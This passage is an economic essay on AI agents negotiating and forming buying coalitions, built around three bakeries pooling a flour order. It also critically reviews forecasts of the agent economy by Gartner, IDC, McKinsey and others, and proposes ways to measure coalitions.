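Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to make it cheaper to enforce promises as well as to negotiate. Krier suggests automatic escrow and reputation systems, with courts to enforce contracts when those systems fail. Such tools could help here, but the contract that worked is awkward to automate. If the buyer doesn't buy at $15,000, both sides would still gain from a sale at a lower price, so the software would have to stop them from trading elsewhere.

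In *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good*, a comment on the chapter by Shahidi and colleagues, Rothschild objects that researchers often judge agents against an all-knowing ideal instead of the people they would replace. That is a fair complaint about many tests, but this game has a human benchmark, and people did better without a firm contract.

People who use agents still have to explain what they want. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, describe a model by the economist Annie Liang in which imperfect AI copies of people search an unlimited population for a good match. In the model, if enough qualities matter, a person does better by meeting just two others face to face. Shahidi and colleagues accept that complicated preferences will slow adoption. Someone selling a house cares mainly about price and speed, whereas a buyer may care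 about dozens of things. Rothschild replies that people are often unsure what they want, and an agent may help them find out. Buying flour is much more like selling a house than buying one, because only a few things matter to the buyer.

### A thousand offers for one mill

Messages that take little effort to write can also reduce the number of deals. Suppose a mill has room for 20 new customers and time to study 100 offers. Of the 1,000 businesses nearby, 50 seriously want to buy. When an offer takes an hour to write, only those 50 write one. The mill studies all 50 offers and fills its 20 places.

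Now agents write the offers for almost nothing, so all 1,000 businesses send one just in case. If the offers look alike, about five of the 100 that the mill studies will come from serious buyers, so the mill will gain about five customers instead of 20.

The mill could have its own agent read every offer. At 2.5 cents a message, the price worked out earlier for GPT-6 Astra, reading 1,000 offers would cost $25. But this helps only if serious offers look different from the rest, and a good agent can make any offer look serious. When an offer took an hour to write, the mill could take that effort as a sign that the sender meant it. A reader commenting on Krier's essay made the same point, that some transaction costs are useful because overcoming them reveals what people really want.

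Shahidi and colleagues see this danger in hiring, where AI makes it easy to flood employers with customised cover letters. They expect platforms to charge for posts or limit them. The internet company Cloudflare already offers "pay-per-crawl", which lets websites charge agents for visits. A $1 fee per offer might keep most of the 950 idle buyers away from the mill without deterring the other 50. Congestion is therefore manageable, but the remedy deliberately undoes part of the saving that agents brought.

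### Firms might grow

Agents make it cheaper to run a firm as well as to deal with outsiders. Coase noted in 1937 that the telephone reduced both costs, so its effect on the size of firms depended on which fell more.

Suppose Alder has its flour tested by an outside laboratory. Arranging a test there costs $20, and organising one in the bakery would cost $25. If agents cut the cost of arranging an outside test to $8 and the cost of organising one in the bakery to $5, Alder should start doing its own tests, even though outside tests have become 60% cheaper to arrange.

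Hadfield and Koh give several reasons to expect larger firms. Agents can share information almost instantly, while people pass on knowledge slowly. People may also avoid work when nobody is watching, and designers can at least try to build agents without a motive to do so. A firm can also copy what one agent learns to all its others. In a model they describe, falling organisational costs can help cause a sudden shift from many specialised firms to a few large ones that operate in many industries.

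Distrust is another reason to keep work inside a company. Two agents that work for the same company have no reason to demand better terms once the other has invested, so the company avoids the problem that stopped the sellers in Yao and colleagues' game. *The Headless Firm* (2026) argues that cheaper outside deals may make firms smaller, but unevenly. Work tied to a company's own record systems may stay inside because switching systems is expensive.

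Shahidi and colleagues predict large shifts in what firms make and what they buy, so firms could grow in some places and shrink in others. Coase's original account suggests that short contracts could replace firms more easily for goods than for labour, because he expected firms to form where a very short contract would be unsatisfactory, which is more often true of labour. Alder can fully specify a sack of flour in advance, but it can't list in the morning everything its driver will need to do that day. Agents could renegotiate whenever the route changed, but a driver who had spent months learning Alder's rounds would then face the same risk as the sellers who adapted their product.

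### Platforms that refuse outside agents

Many deals take place on platforms, whose owners can decide which agents to admit. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish "bring-your-own" agents, which work for their users on any site, from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends to its visitors. A platform's agent may work more smoothly and have better data, but it may also steer people towards what suits the platform.

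Suppose a flour marketplace takes a 5% commission. It earns $75 if the three bakeries order separately at full price, but $67.50 if they order together at 90 cents a kilo. The marketplace therefore has no reason to have its own agent suggest a joint order, and some reason to keep out other agents that would.

By September 2025, platforms were trying to block outside agents through lawsuits, terms of service and files that list what automated visitors may access. Agents can get around some of these barriers by imitating a person using a browser. Shahidi and colleagues see arguments for and against blocking, since outside agents use data that platforms pay to collect, but a ban can protect a monopoly. They want regulators to protect access but also think platforms may need compensation.

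Rothschild doesn't think agents that imitate people can last, because they are unreliable and businesses resist them. He expects consumers' agents to deal directly with businesses' agents instead. But he warns that large platforms could keep communication between agents artificially difficult, so that customers stay and the platforms keep most of the gains. Closed platforms also offer some protection against fraud, and an open network would have to provide that protection in another way.

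### From two parties to three

The argument gives good reason to expect more automated deals between two parties, at least for standard goods with simple terms. Shahidi and colleagues expect people to adopt agents first in high-stakes markets where they already hire someone to act for them, such as property and recruitment. Rothschild thinks that once businesses have reorganized their work around agents, the gains may come from small, frequent deals, such as content sold to machines for less than a cent. Both kinds of deal need only a buyer and a seller.

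The argument needs further support for coalitions of three or more. In *Confining the Coase Theorem*, Paltseva and Ellingsen find that two parties who can make contracts freely always reach an efficient result in their model. When there are more than two parties and each can choose whether to join the talks, they never reach an efficient result in some situations.

In Krier's boldest example, the agents of 10,000 residents form a coalition "in a nanosecond" and name their price for accepting a factory's pollution. He calls such groups "flash coalitions". He accepts that the law must first settle whether the factory has a right to pollute or the residents have a right to clean air, though each answer creates its own difficulty.

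If the residents have the right, any of them can hold out for more money. For homeowners facing a developer, Krier proposes a club in which each owner privately states a minimum price and software makes a single offer on behalf of all. He argues that nobody gains by exaggerating because everyone receives the same price, but the owner with the highest minimum can sometimes gain. If three owners would accept $10,000, $20,000 and $30,000, a common price has to be at least $30,000 to satisfy them all, and the third owner could push it up by claiming to need $40,000. Krier would also charge owners a tax or fee based on the price they claim, which would make exaggeration costly.

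If the factory has the right to pollute, the residents have to pay for cleaner air, and each would rather let the others pay. Suppose a filter costs $595 and is worth $10 to each of 100 households. Sixty households can just cover the cost at $9.92 each, which leaves each of them 8 cents better off. The other 40 have no reason to join, because they will get the clean air anyway. If taking part costs even 10 cents, the 60 would lose by joining too. Agents that cut the cost of joining from $5 to 10 cents would therefore still leave the filter unbought, though it is worth $1,000 to the neighbourhood. Dixit and Olson (1997), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, likewise found that even very small transaction costs could upset the efficient outcome in a simple model of a shared benefit.

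A contract that takes effect only if all 100 households sign, each paying $5.95, still leaves each household an incentive to refuse. If one refuses, the other 99 would still rather pay $6.01 each than go without the filter, so the household that refused can expect them to write a new contract that leaves it out, which agents make easy to do.

Companies can face the same problem. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) considers firms that replace workers with AI, which reduces demand for one another's products. The firms would do better as a group if they automated less, but the paper concludes that bargaining could not keep them all in an agreement to do so.

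Coase was more optimistic about small groups. In *The Coase Theorem and the Empty Core*, he returned to the two smoky factories and the laundry, two of which can always gain by abandoning a three-way deal. He calculated that if pairs kept replacing one another's agreements and split each gain equally, the three firms would earn about $4,333, $9,333 and $25,333 on average. Under one possible three-way deal, they would earn $4,750, $9,750 and $25,500, so all three would have reason to sign a contract with heavy penalties for leaving. But when smoke affected large numbers of people, Coase had thought in 1960, government regulation might well work better than bargaining.

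The flour order avoids some of these difficulties. It involves only three bakeries, and a bakery that stays out doesn't get the discount. But the coalition also has to do better than a standing firm. A wholesaler that bought flour in bulk and sold it at 93 cents a kilo would save each bakery $35, without the bakeries having to find partners or negotiate how to divide the savings. The coalition saves each of them $50, which is $15 more. If the wholesaler uses agents to cut its own costs and lowers its price to 91 cents, the coalition's advantage falls to $5.

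## Forecasts and how far things have come

By late 2026, agents were negotiating real contracts, but usually with a person on the other side. Forecasts of the agent economy seldom distinguish between agents negotiating with people and agents negotiating with each other. They count agents, purchases or dollars, any of which could grow very large without agents forming a single coalition like the bakeries'.

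### Whom agents deal with today

Most of the commercial examples come from procurement, the part of a company that buys what it needs to operate. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) reports that Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone use agents to handle more supplier deals than their staff could, and that the contracts are binding. It also mentions 180,000 negotiations between agents, but those took place in Vaccaro and colleagues' research competition.

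Walmart's software comes from Pactum, whose co-founder wanted to take the human out of at least one side of a negotiation, according to Fortune (2021). The agent works through a chatbot, so a supplier's salesperson can type replies. Pactum reports that more than 50 large companies run $55 billion of spending through its system, and that Honeywell has used it for over 2,500 autonomous negotiations. Pactum's figures don't show how much of the $55 billion the agents negotiated or how many suppliers replied with agents of their own.

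People often still approve the final deal. *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*, from MIT's logistics centre (CTL), reports that a human expert does so at Maersk. Bao Yilong's *a16z对话* summarises an October 2026 podcast in which Vladimir Keil, who runs the procurement start-up Lio, described a gradual handover. The agent starts with deals of $10,000 or $20,000 and suggests what to do in each round, subject to a person's confirmation. As customers come to trust the agent, they let it negotiate larger purchases by itself.

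Keil thinks the best opportunity is in purchases under $50,000, which large companies seldom haggle over because they lack the staff. In his view, even a mediocre agent carries almost no risk there, since the alternative is to pay the asking price. That is true only if the agent can't accept a worse deal, and some agents in Zhu and colleagues' tests paid more than the retail price.

Electronic auctions are more common, but they don't require an agent. Maersk had held over 10,000 by June 2023, and Walmart used them for 65% of its indirect spending in 2022, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Procurement in the Age of Automation*. Suppliers bid under fixed rules, so a count of "automated negotiations" that includes auctions overstates how much agents bargain.

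A survey by the research firm IDC suggests that procurement does not lead companies' use of AI, although PYMNTS describes it as the leader. *Preparing for the Agent Economy* (Perilli, 2026) reports that 19% of 992 enterprises were investing in agents for procurement in December 2025, compared with 60% for IT. Only legal work ranked lower among the ten areas listed.

Open platforms come closer to the setting in which the bakeries' agents met. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (Dey and Viradecha, 2026) reports that Agentverse, where anyone can register an agent, had over 36,000 of them in March 2026. These agents can find one another, exchange messages and make payments, so they could bargain. But the figure counts all registered agents, some of which may be idle. The platform was also unfinished. Its documentation listed about 204 functions for outside software, of which Dey and Viradecha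 found 29 that worked with an ordinary access key and 15 that needed something more.

Agents can also pay one another, but the corporate backing for Mastercard's payment service at its launch shows interest in the service rather than use of it. Even a large number of payments would be little evidence of bargaining, because an agent that pays a website a fraction of a cent for a page is accepting the listed price.

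Shopping agents, too, mostly deal with websites. *The agentic commerce opportunity* (Schumacher, Roberts and Giebel, 2025), a report for the consultancy McKinsey, distinguishes agents that use a shop's website from agents that negotiate with the shop's own agent. Its examples of existing products, such as Perplexity's shopping tool and checkout inside ChatGPT, let an agent find goods and pay for them.

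McKinsey's Mahajan, Mayer and colleagues (2026), in *The automation curve in agentic commerce*, rank shopping tools by how much the customer delegates:

| Level | What the customer delegates |
|---|---|
| 0 | Repeat deliveries on a fixed schedule |
| 1 | Comparing products |
| 2 | Filling a basket for approval |
| 3 | Buying within set rules |
| 4 | Pursuing a lasting goal, such as a monthly budget |
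| 5 | Negotiating with other agents |

They describe level 5 as still emerging. Alder's agent would be at level 3 if it bought flour whenever the price fell below $1.00. Even the level 5 examples show a shopper's agent dealing with sellers and specialised services, not several shoppers combining their orders.

The futurist Magnus Lindkvist, who advises companies, expects agents to haggle with one another over business purchases. For now he sees only "a mild interest" among his clients, most of whom use AI for quick research, according to Business Leader's *Agentic commerce* of September 2026.

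### Forecasts that count agents

The largest forecast comes from Refai-Ahmed, Tatipamula and colleagues (2025), in *When Intelligence Overloads Infrastructure*. They expect 50 to 100 billion agents in 2026 and 2 to 5 trillion in 2036. Dey and Viradecha cite this as a rise of more than a hundredfold, but the paper itself puts it at up to about a hundredfold, and its main formula gives less:

agents = 25 billion × 1.05^t × 2 × 50^(t/10),

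where t is the number of years after 2026. The first part is the number of devices connected to the internet, which grows by 5% a year. The second is the number of agents per device, which rises from 2 to 100. After ten years there are about 41 billion devices and 4.1 trillion agents, 81 times as many as at the start.

Almost all of this growth comes from the assumed number of agents per device, which rises fiftyfold while the number of devices rises by 63%. The paper also gives an alternative formula, in which growth slows as the total nears a ceiling of 5 trillion agents. Starting from 50 billion, this formula gives about 1.8 trillion in 2036.

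The paper also counts chatbots, AI built into devices, and microservices, small programs that each do one part of a larger job. Some of these, such as a microservice that resizes photographs, have nothing to negotiate. Some of the other figures are also inconsistent. The paper puts daily internet traffic in 2026 at about 100 exabytes in one passage and at most 1 exabyte in another. Two of its five authors work for the chipmaker AMD and the network supplier Ericsson, which would gain if customers prepared for growth on this scale.

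IDC's *Agent Adoption* (2025) forecasts more than 1 billion active agents by 2029, 40 times as many as in 2025. That implies about 25 million in 2025, whereas Refai-Ahmed and colleagues forecast at least 50 billion in 2026. One year of growth could not plausibly explain a 2,000-fold difference, so the two forecasts must cover different things.

IDC also expects these agents to take 217 billion actions a day in 2029, at a cost of $68 billion a year, or less than a tenth of a cent per action. A negotiating message cost 2.5 cents at GPT-6 Astra's prices, so unless prices fall sharply, most of the actions would have to be much smaller than an offer in a negotiation.

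IDC had earlier projected 1.3 billion agents by 2028, a figure Microsoft (2025) used in a presentation. Microsoft, which sells agents, had sponsored the document containing the projection. The later forecast is for fewer agents by 2029, though IDC may also have changed its method. IDC sells research to technology companies and their customers.

More agents may not mean much more useful work. The research firm Gartner (2025) predicts that agents will outnumber human salespeople by ten to one in 2028, but that fewer than 40% of salespeople will say agents have made them more productive.

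Shiller (2026) takes a less commercial approach in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, written for the research organisation Rethink Priorities. He is interested in AI systems that might deserve moral consideration, so his count doesn't answer the question about bargaining either. But one of his two methods would suit it. He estimates how widely people will adopt each possible use. A forecaster could do the same for flour buying, freight and holiday rentals, and ask in each case whether buyers would gain by pooling their orders.

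### Forecasts that count money and purchases

The most quoted business forecast also comes from Gartner (2025), a firm that advises companies on which technology to buy. In October 2025, it predicted that AI agents would act as intermediaries in 90% of purchases between businesses by 2028, with more than $15 trillion passing through "AI agent exchanges". Investors have repeated the forecast, including the venture firm Activant Capital, whose *Agentic Procurement* argues that procurement will be the first market where software buys from software on a large scale.

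How plausible the forecast is depends on what counts as an intermediary. BizTechReports (2026) reports that 45% of the 646 business buyers Gartner surveyed in August and September 2025 had used AI during a recent purchase. If asking a chatbot to compare suppliers counts, that share only has to double. If the agent has to negotiate and place the order, the current share is far lower and 2028 looks much too early.

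People can use the word "negotiation" loosely in forecasts. In an older one, Gartner (2024) predicted that half of all organisations would use AI to support supplier negotiations by 2027, but the tools it meant analyse the risks in a contract and edit the text, so the prediction could come true without any agent making an offer.

Schumacher and colleagues at McKinsey estimate that agents could "orchestrate" $3 trillion to $5 trillion in sales of consumer goods worldwide by 2030, including up to $1 trillion in the United States. The estimate excludes services and sales between businesses. McKinsey calculated it from US census data and its own forecasts of adoption, so the speed of adoption is an assumption. McKinsey also advises retailers on how to respond to such changes.

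IDC expects consumers in Asia and the Pacific, excluding Japan, to spend only $32 billion by 2028 through phone agents that shop by themselves, according to BizTechReports' *Consumers in Asia/Pacific to Spend $32 billion on Programmatic Shopping*. Even McKinsey's lower figure is more than 90 times as large. McKinsey's figure covers the whole world and a later year, but much of the difference probably comes from including sales in which an agent only helps. McKinsey's *Europe’s agentic commerce moment* makes a similar distinction, finding that people's use of AI to discover and compare products is growing quickly while full autonomy remains limited.

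In its list for 2026, Gartner also predicts that 20% of monetary transactions will be programmable by 2030, meaning that the payment carries its own terms and conditions. Such terms could help the bakeries by releasing Alder's $450 to the mill only if Birch and Cedar had paid as well. But Gartner warns that incompatible systems may keep agents from becoming true economic actors.

### Forecasts that mention agents dealing with agents

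A few vaguer predictions involve agents on both sides of a negotiation. Yossi Levi, founder of the car-trade media business Car Dealership Guy, predicts that by 2029 a buyer's agent will negotiate directly with a dealership's agent. Cerca News' *AI Agents Could Begin Negotiating Car Purchases With Each Other* (2026) summarises the prediction, which includes no number of cars, so a single sale could fulfil it. Levi knows the trade, having founded an online car retailer, but people who run trade media businesses have a reason to predict changes that dealers will want to read about.

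Mastercard, which earns money when people pay by card, worked with Lindkvist and other futurists on a forecast for 2030. They expect one in ten consumers to let an AI assistant shop and pay for them, starting with routine purchases such as groceries, and agents to negotiate for shoppers on a large scale. The forecast is based partly on a survey of 26,000 people in households with teenagers. A third of the teenagers used AI every week, and 36% of those would let an assistant choose and pay for all their shopping. That is about 12% of all the teenagers, but their survey answers are weak evidence of what adults will do in four years.

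Anthropic, which sells the models that many agents run on, made a broader prediction in August 2026, writing that interactions between agents "could plausibly exceed" those involving people before the world understands how to make them go well. It gave no date or quantity, and it described true multi-agent systems as still in their infancy.

The prediction could come true without any trade between strangers. The agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem exchanged 2.7 million messages, all within OpenAI. A few thousand projects like that would produce billions of interactions between agents without forming any coalitions.

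### One flour order, counted five ways

The bakeries show why these forecasts can't be added together or checked against one another. Suppose a simple order at full price takes two messages, one to order and one to confirm, while the joint order takes 60 because the agents have to bargain. If each mill, bakery or coalition uses one agent per principal, the counts are:

| What is counted | Three separate orders | One joint order |
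|---|---|---|
| Agents | 4 | 4 |
| Messages | 6 | 60 |
| Purchases | 3 | 1 |
| Money spent | $1,500 | $1,350 |
| Temporary coalitions | 0 | 1 |

Pooling the order leaves the number of agents unchanged and multiplies the messages by ten. It also reduces the number of purchases and, because the coalition forms to pay less, the money spent. If such coalitions became common, a forecast in dollars could look less successful. Counting messages can overstate progress, because three agents that negotiate for an hour without agreeing and buy nothing would send more messages than three that agree at once.

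### Forecasts whose dates have passed

Most of these predictions are for dates between 2027 and 2036, but a few are old enough to check. IDC predicted that half of all organisations would use agents set up for particular business functions by 2025. In December 2025, it reported that 40% of American enterprises and 27% of Chinese ones had agents in production. The comparison is rough, because an organisation can use an agent before putting one into production, and the later figures cover only two countries. Still, the figures suggest that adoption was somewhat slower than IDC had expected.

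IDC (2025) predicted that by 2026, 40% of job roles at the world's 2,000 largest companies would involve working with AI agents. This prediction is also due this month, but it will be hard to check because "working with" could mean supervising an agent all day or asking one an occasional question.

*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a paper on agents that employees install without permission, treats analysts' predictions and vendors' surveys as grey literature, meaning work published outside the usual academic channels. It also cites a Gartner forecast that companies will cancel more than 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027. This need not contradict more optimistic forecasts, because companies can start many more projects than they cancel. For example, Gartner (2026) expects 60% of enterprises that use supply-chain software to have adopted agent features by 2030, up from 5% in 2025.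 A company that adopts such a feature and later abandons it might count towards both forecasts.

### From a billion agents to a few coalitions

None of these forecasts counts temporary coalitions. An example can show how little we can infer about them from the total number of agents. It starts with IDC's forecast of a billion agents in 2029 and applies two sets of made-up percentages, one low and one high. Each percentage is a share of the line above.

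| Agents | Low shares | Number left | High shares | Number left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All active agents | – | 1 billion | – | 1 billion |
| Deal with agents of other principals | 5% | 50 million | 20% | 200 million |
| Bargain with them over terms | 10% | 5 million | 50% | 100 million |
| Join groups of three or more that act together | 2% | 100,000 | 20% | 20 million |

One agent in 10,000 ever joins such a group with the low shares and one in 50 with the high shares, which is 200 times as many from the same total. The last line depends as much on the three percentages as on the total, but people who forecast the agent economy have concentrated on the total.

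Short coalitions are also hard to observe while they exist. Suppose each of the 100,000 agents joins one group of three a day for ten minutes. They would form about 33,000 coalitions a day, but only about 230 would exist worldwide at a typical moment. If the same low shares applied to the agents registered on Agentverse in March 2026, three or four agents would take part, just enough for one group of three.

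Suppliers that receive offers from automated buyers may start using agents to answer them, which would raise the share of agents that deal with other principals' agents. Cheaper negotiation could then lead more of these agents to bargain, as Shahidi and colleagues argue. But coalitions will spread only where several buyers want the same thing at the same time and a larger order saves enough to be worth dividing.

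Mahajan and colleagues expect people to delegate most readily when a purchase is routine and they would hardly regret a mistake. Buying flour fits both conditions. They also expect businesses to hand over authority more slowly than consumers do, because budget owners, lawyers and risk teams all have a say, though delegation could then spread further once a company has written the rules down. A baker who owns the shop can decide alone, so small firms might form coalitions earlier than large ones. Small firms also have more to gain from a discount that large firms already get by themselves.

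### What to measure

To count coalitions, a marketplace could record every agreement that binds at least three parties and check that the parties have different owners, so that one company's team of agents isn't counted as a coalition. If agents adopted a public standard for signed agreements among several parties, such as the proposed ERC-8001, anyone could count the completed agreements.

For each agreement, four further facts would be useful:

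- How long it lasted, and whether it ended because the job was done or because a member left for a better offer.
- Whether the final terms differed from the first offer, which is the simplest sign that the agents bargained.
- What each member paid, compared with what it would have paid alone.
- Whether a person approved the deal, changed it or cancelled it afterwards.

A marketplace should also record failed attempts, because the number of completed agreements doesn't show how often agents succeed. Agents that form 1,000 groups in a day are good at it if they made 1,000 attempts, but they are mostly wasting one another's time if they made 50,000.

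Much of the data needed to judge how widely agents negotiate does not yet exist. In *The Agentic Economy*, Gondauri and Batiashvili (2026) wanted to measure how far economic activity has passed to agents and robots, but comparable worldwide data on delegated tasks and human intervention were not available. They relied instead on indirect signs such as investment in AI and the electricity used by data centres, both of which could double without any change in how often agents bargain.

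Records can also disappear quickly. Agentverse keeps the logs of the agents it hosts for only a limited period, so a coalition that lasted ten minutes in March may have no surviving record by December. Agents that bargain over private channels may leave no public record. Researchers could fill part of the gap by asking a random sample of businesses whether their agents had bought anything jointly in the past month, and with whom. They would also have to ask the mills, because a baker who only reads about the order afterwards may not know there was a coalition.
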